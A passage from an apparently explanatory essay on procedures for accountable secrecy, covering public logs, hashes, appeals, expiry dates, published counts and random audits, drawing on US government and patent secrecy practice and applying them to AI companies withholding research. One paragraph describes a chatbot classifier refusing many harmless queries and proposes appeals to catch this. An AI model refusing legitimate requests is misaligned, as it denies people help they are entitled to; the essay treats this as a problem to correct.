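Any missing part would be a reason to refuse the restriction. This rule would have exposed the gap in Judge Warren's reasoning about the hydrogen bomb article, because he never estimated the likelihood of the nuclear war he feared.

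A public log would then list the type of material withheld, the level of disclosure, the date for reconsideration and the committee members' names. Anyone could challenge the restriction, the choice of members, or a failure to reconsider on time. A new committee would hear the challenge, and at least half its members would have to be new to the case.

The procedure mainly helps with accountability, because outsiders would know that a restriction exists and who approved it. It helps less with self-interest, since the lead researcher sits on the committee and a company's own staff can fill another seat. It doesn't make anyone better at recognising danger or keeping secrets. The procedure is also untested. Navaie checked whether reviewers could score eight published papers consistently against the wider code of research standards, but didn't test the committee.

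The log could itself create an attention hazard. An entry on 16 November saying that Anthropic was withholding a result in cryptography would have started speculation immediately. But speculation started within days anyway, and an entry that said when the decision would be reconsidered would have given people something more reliable than rumours. The risk would be smaller if companies made such entries routinely and described the subject only in broad terms.

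A hash could make the log more trustworthy. If the company published a hash of the withheld paper on the day it logged it, readers could later confirm that the released version was the same document. The hash would also prove that the company had the paper by that date, so the researchers could claim credit for the discovery without a journal or committee to vouch for them.

### Do appeals, expiry dates and published counts work?

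US government secrecy offers some evidence on all three. Since the 1990s, people who fail to get a classified document released have been able to appeal to a panel of senior officials from several agencies. The panel has released at least part of most of the documents it has ruled on. This shows that a second group of officials often disagrees with the first, though it doesn't mean that most secrets are unjustified, because people probably appeal the weakest decisions. The main problem is that many appeals have taken years.

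An appeal is harder to make without being able to read the material in dispute. *The Progressive*'s lawyers were in this position when Warren issued a secret opinion. Britain partly solves this problem in some national security cases by using a "special advocate", a lawyer with a security clearance. The advocate reads the secret evidence and argues on behalf of the person it concerns, but normally can't discuss it with them afterwards. A scientist with a clearance could do the same for outside researchers who want a withheld result.

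Appeals against refused answers would have to be much quicker and cheaper. If a chatbot refused 50,000 queries a day and users appealed 1% of those refusals, the company would have 500 appeals a day to review. At five minutes each, five or six people could handle them. The company would also learn from the appeals which harmless questions its classifier was blocking.

Expiry dates work best when release is automatic. In 1995 President Clinton ordered most secret records of historical value to become public after 25 years unless an agency had a specific reason to keep them secret. Agencies declassified roughly 200 million pages a year in 1996 and 1997, compared with an average of about 13 million a year from 1980 to 1994. The order probably explains much of the increase, although the government postponed the first deadline from 2000 to the end of 2006. Restricted Data is exempt from automatic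 release, which is reasonable for bomb designs that are as dangerous now as they were in 1950.

Expiry dates are much less effective if officials can easily extend them. Agencies can renew patent secrecy orders indefinitely, and in fiscal 2024 the Patent Office rescinded less than 1% of the orders in force. Some of those inventions may well need to stay secret, but a fresh review of each one would probably have ended more of the orders. A better rule would require stronger reasons for each renewal and let a different body decide after the second or third.

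The Patent Office publishes counts of its secrecy orders, so outsiders know that new orders have risen sharply since fiscal 2020, though they can't tell why. The government's report on software flaws was less useful because it gave the number disclosed but not the number kept secret. A useful report from an AI company would give both numbers, along with how long the company had withheld each result and how many decisions it had reversed on appeal. The company could group subjects broadly so that a new entry didn't point rivals to a particular cipher or virus.

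Even a complete count can't show whether the decisions were right. Someone independent has to read some of the withheld material to check, and Navaie includes random audits among the safeguards in the wider code. The auditor would not need to read much. If 30% of the withheld results had been withheld wrongly, a random sample of 20 would almost certainly include at least one mistake, and if the share was 10%, it would do so about 88% of the time. The public would have to trust the auditor to recognise the mistakes and keep the rightly withheld results secret, but a theft from the auditor would expose only the 20 sampled results instead of the whole collection.
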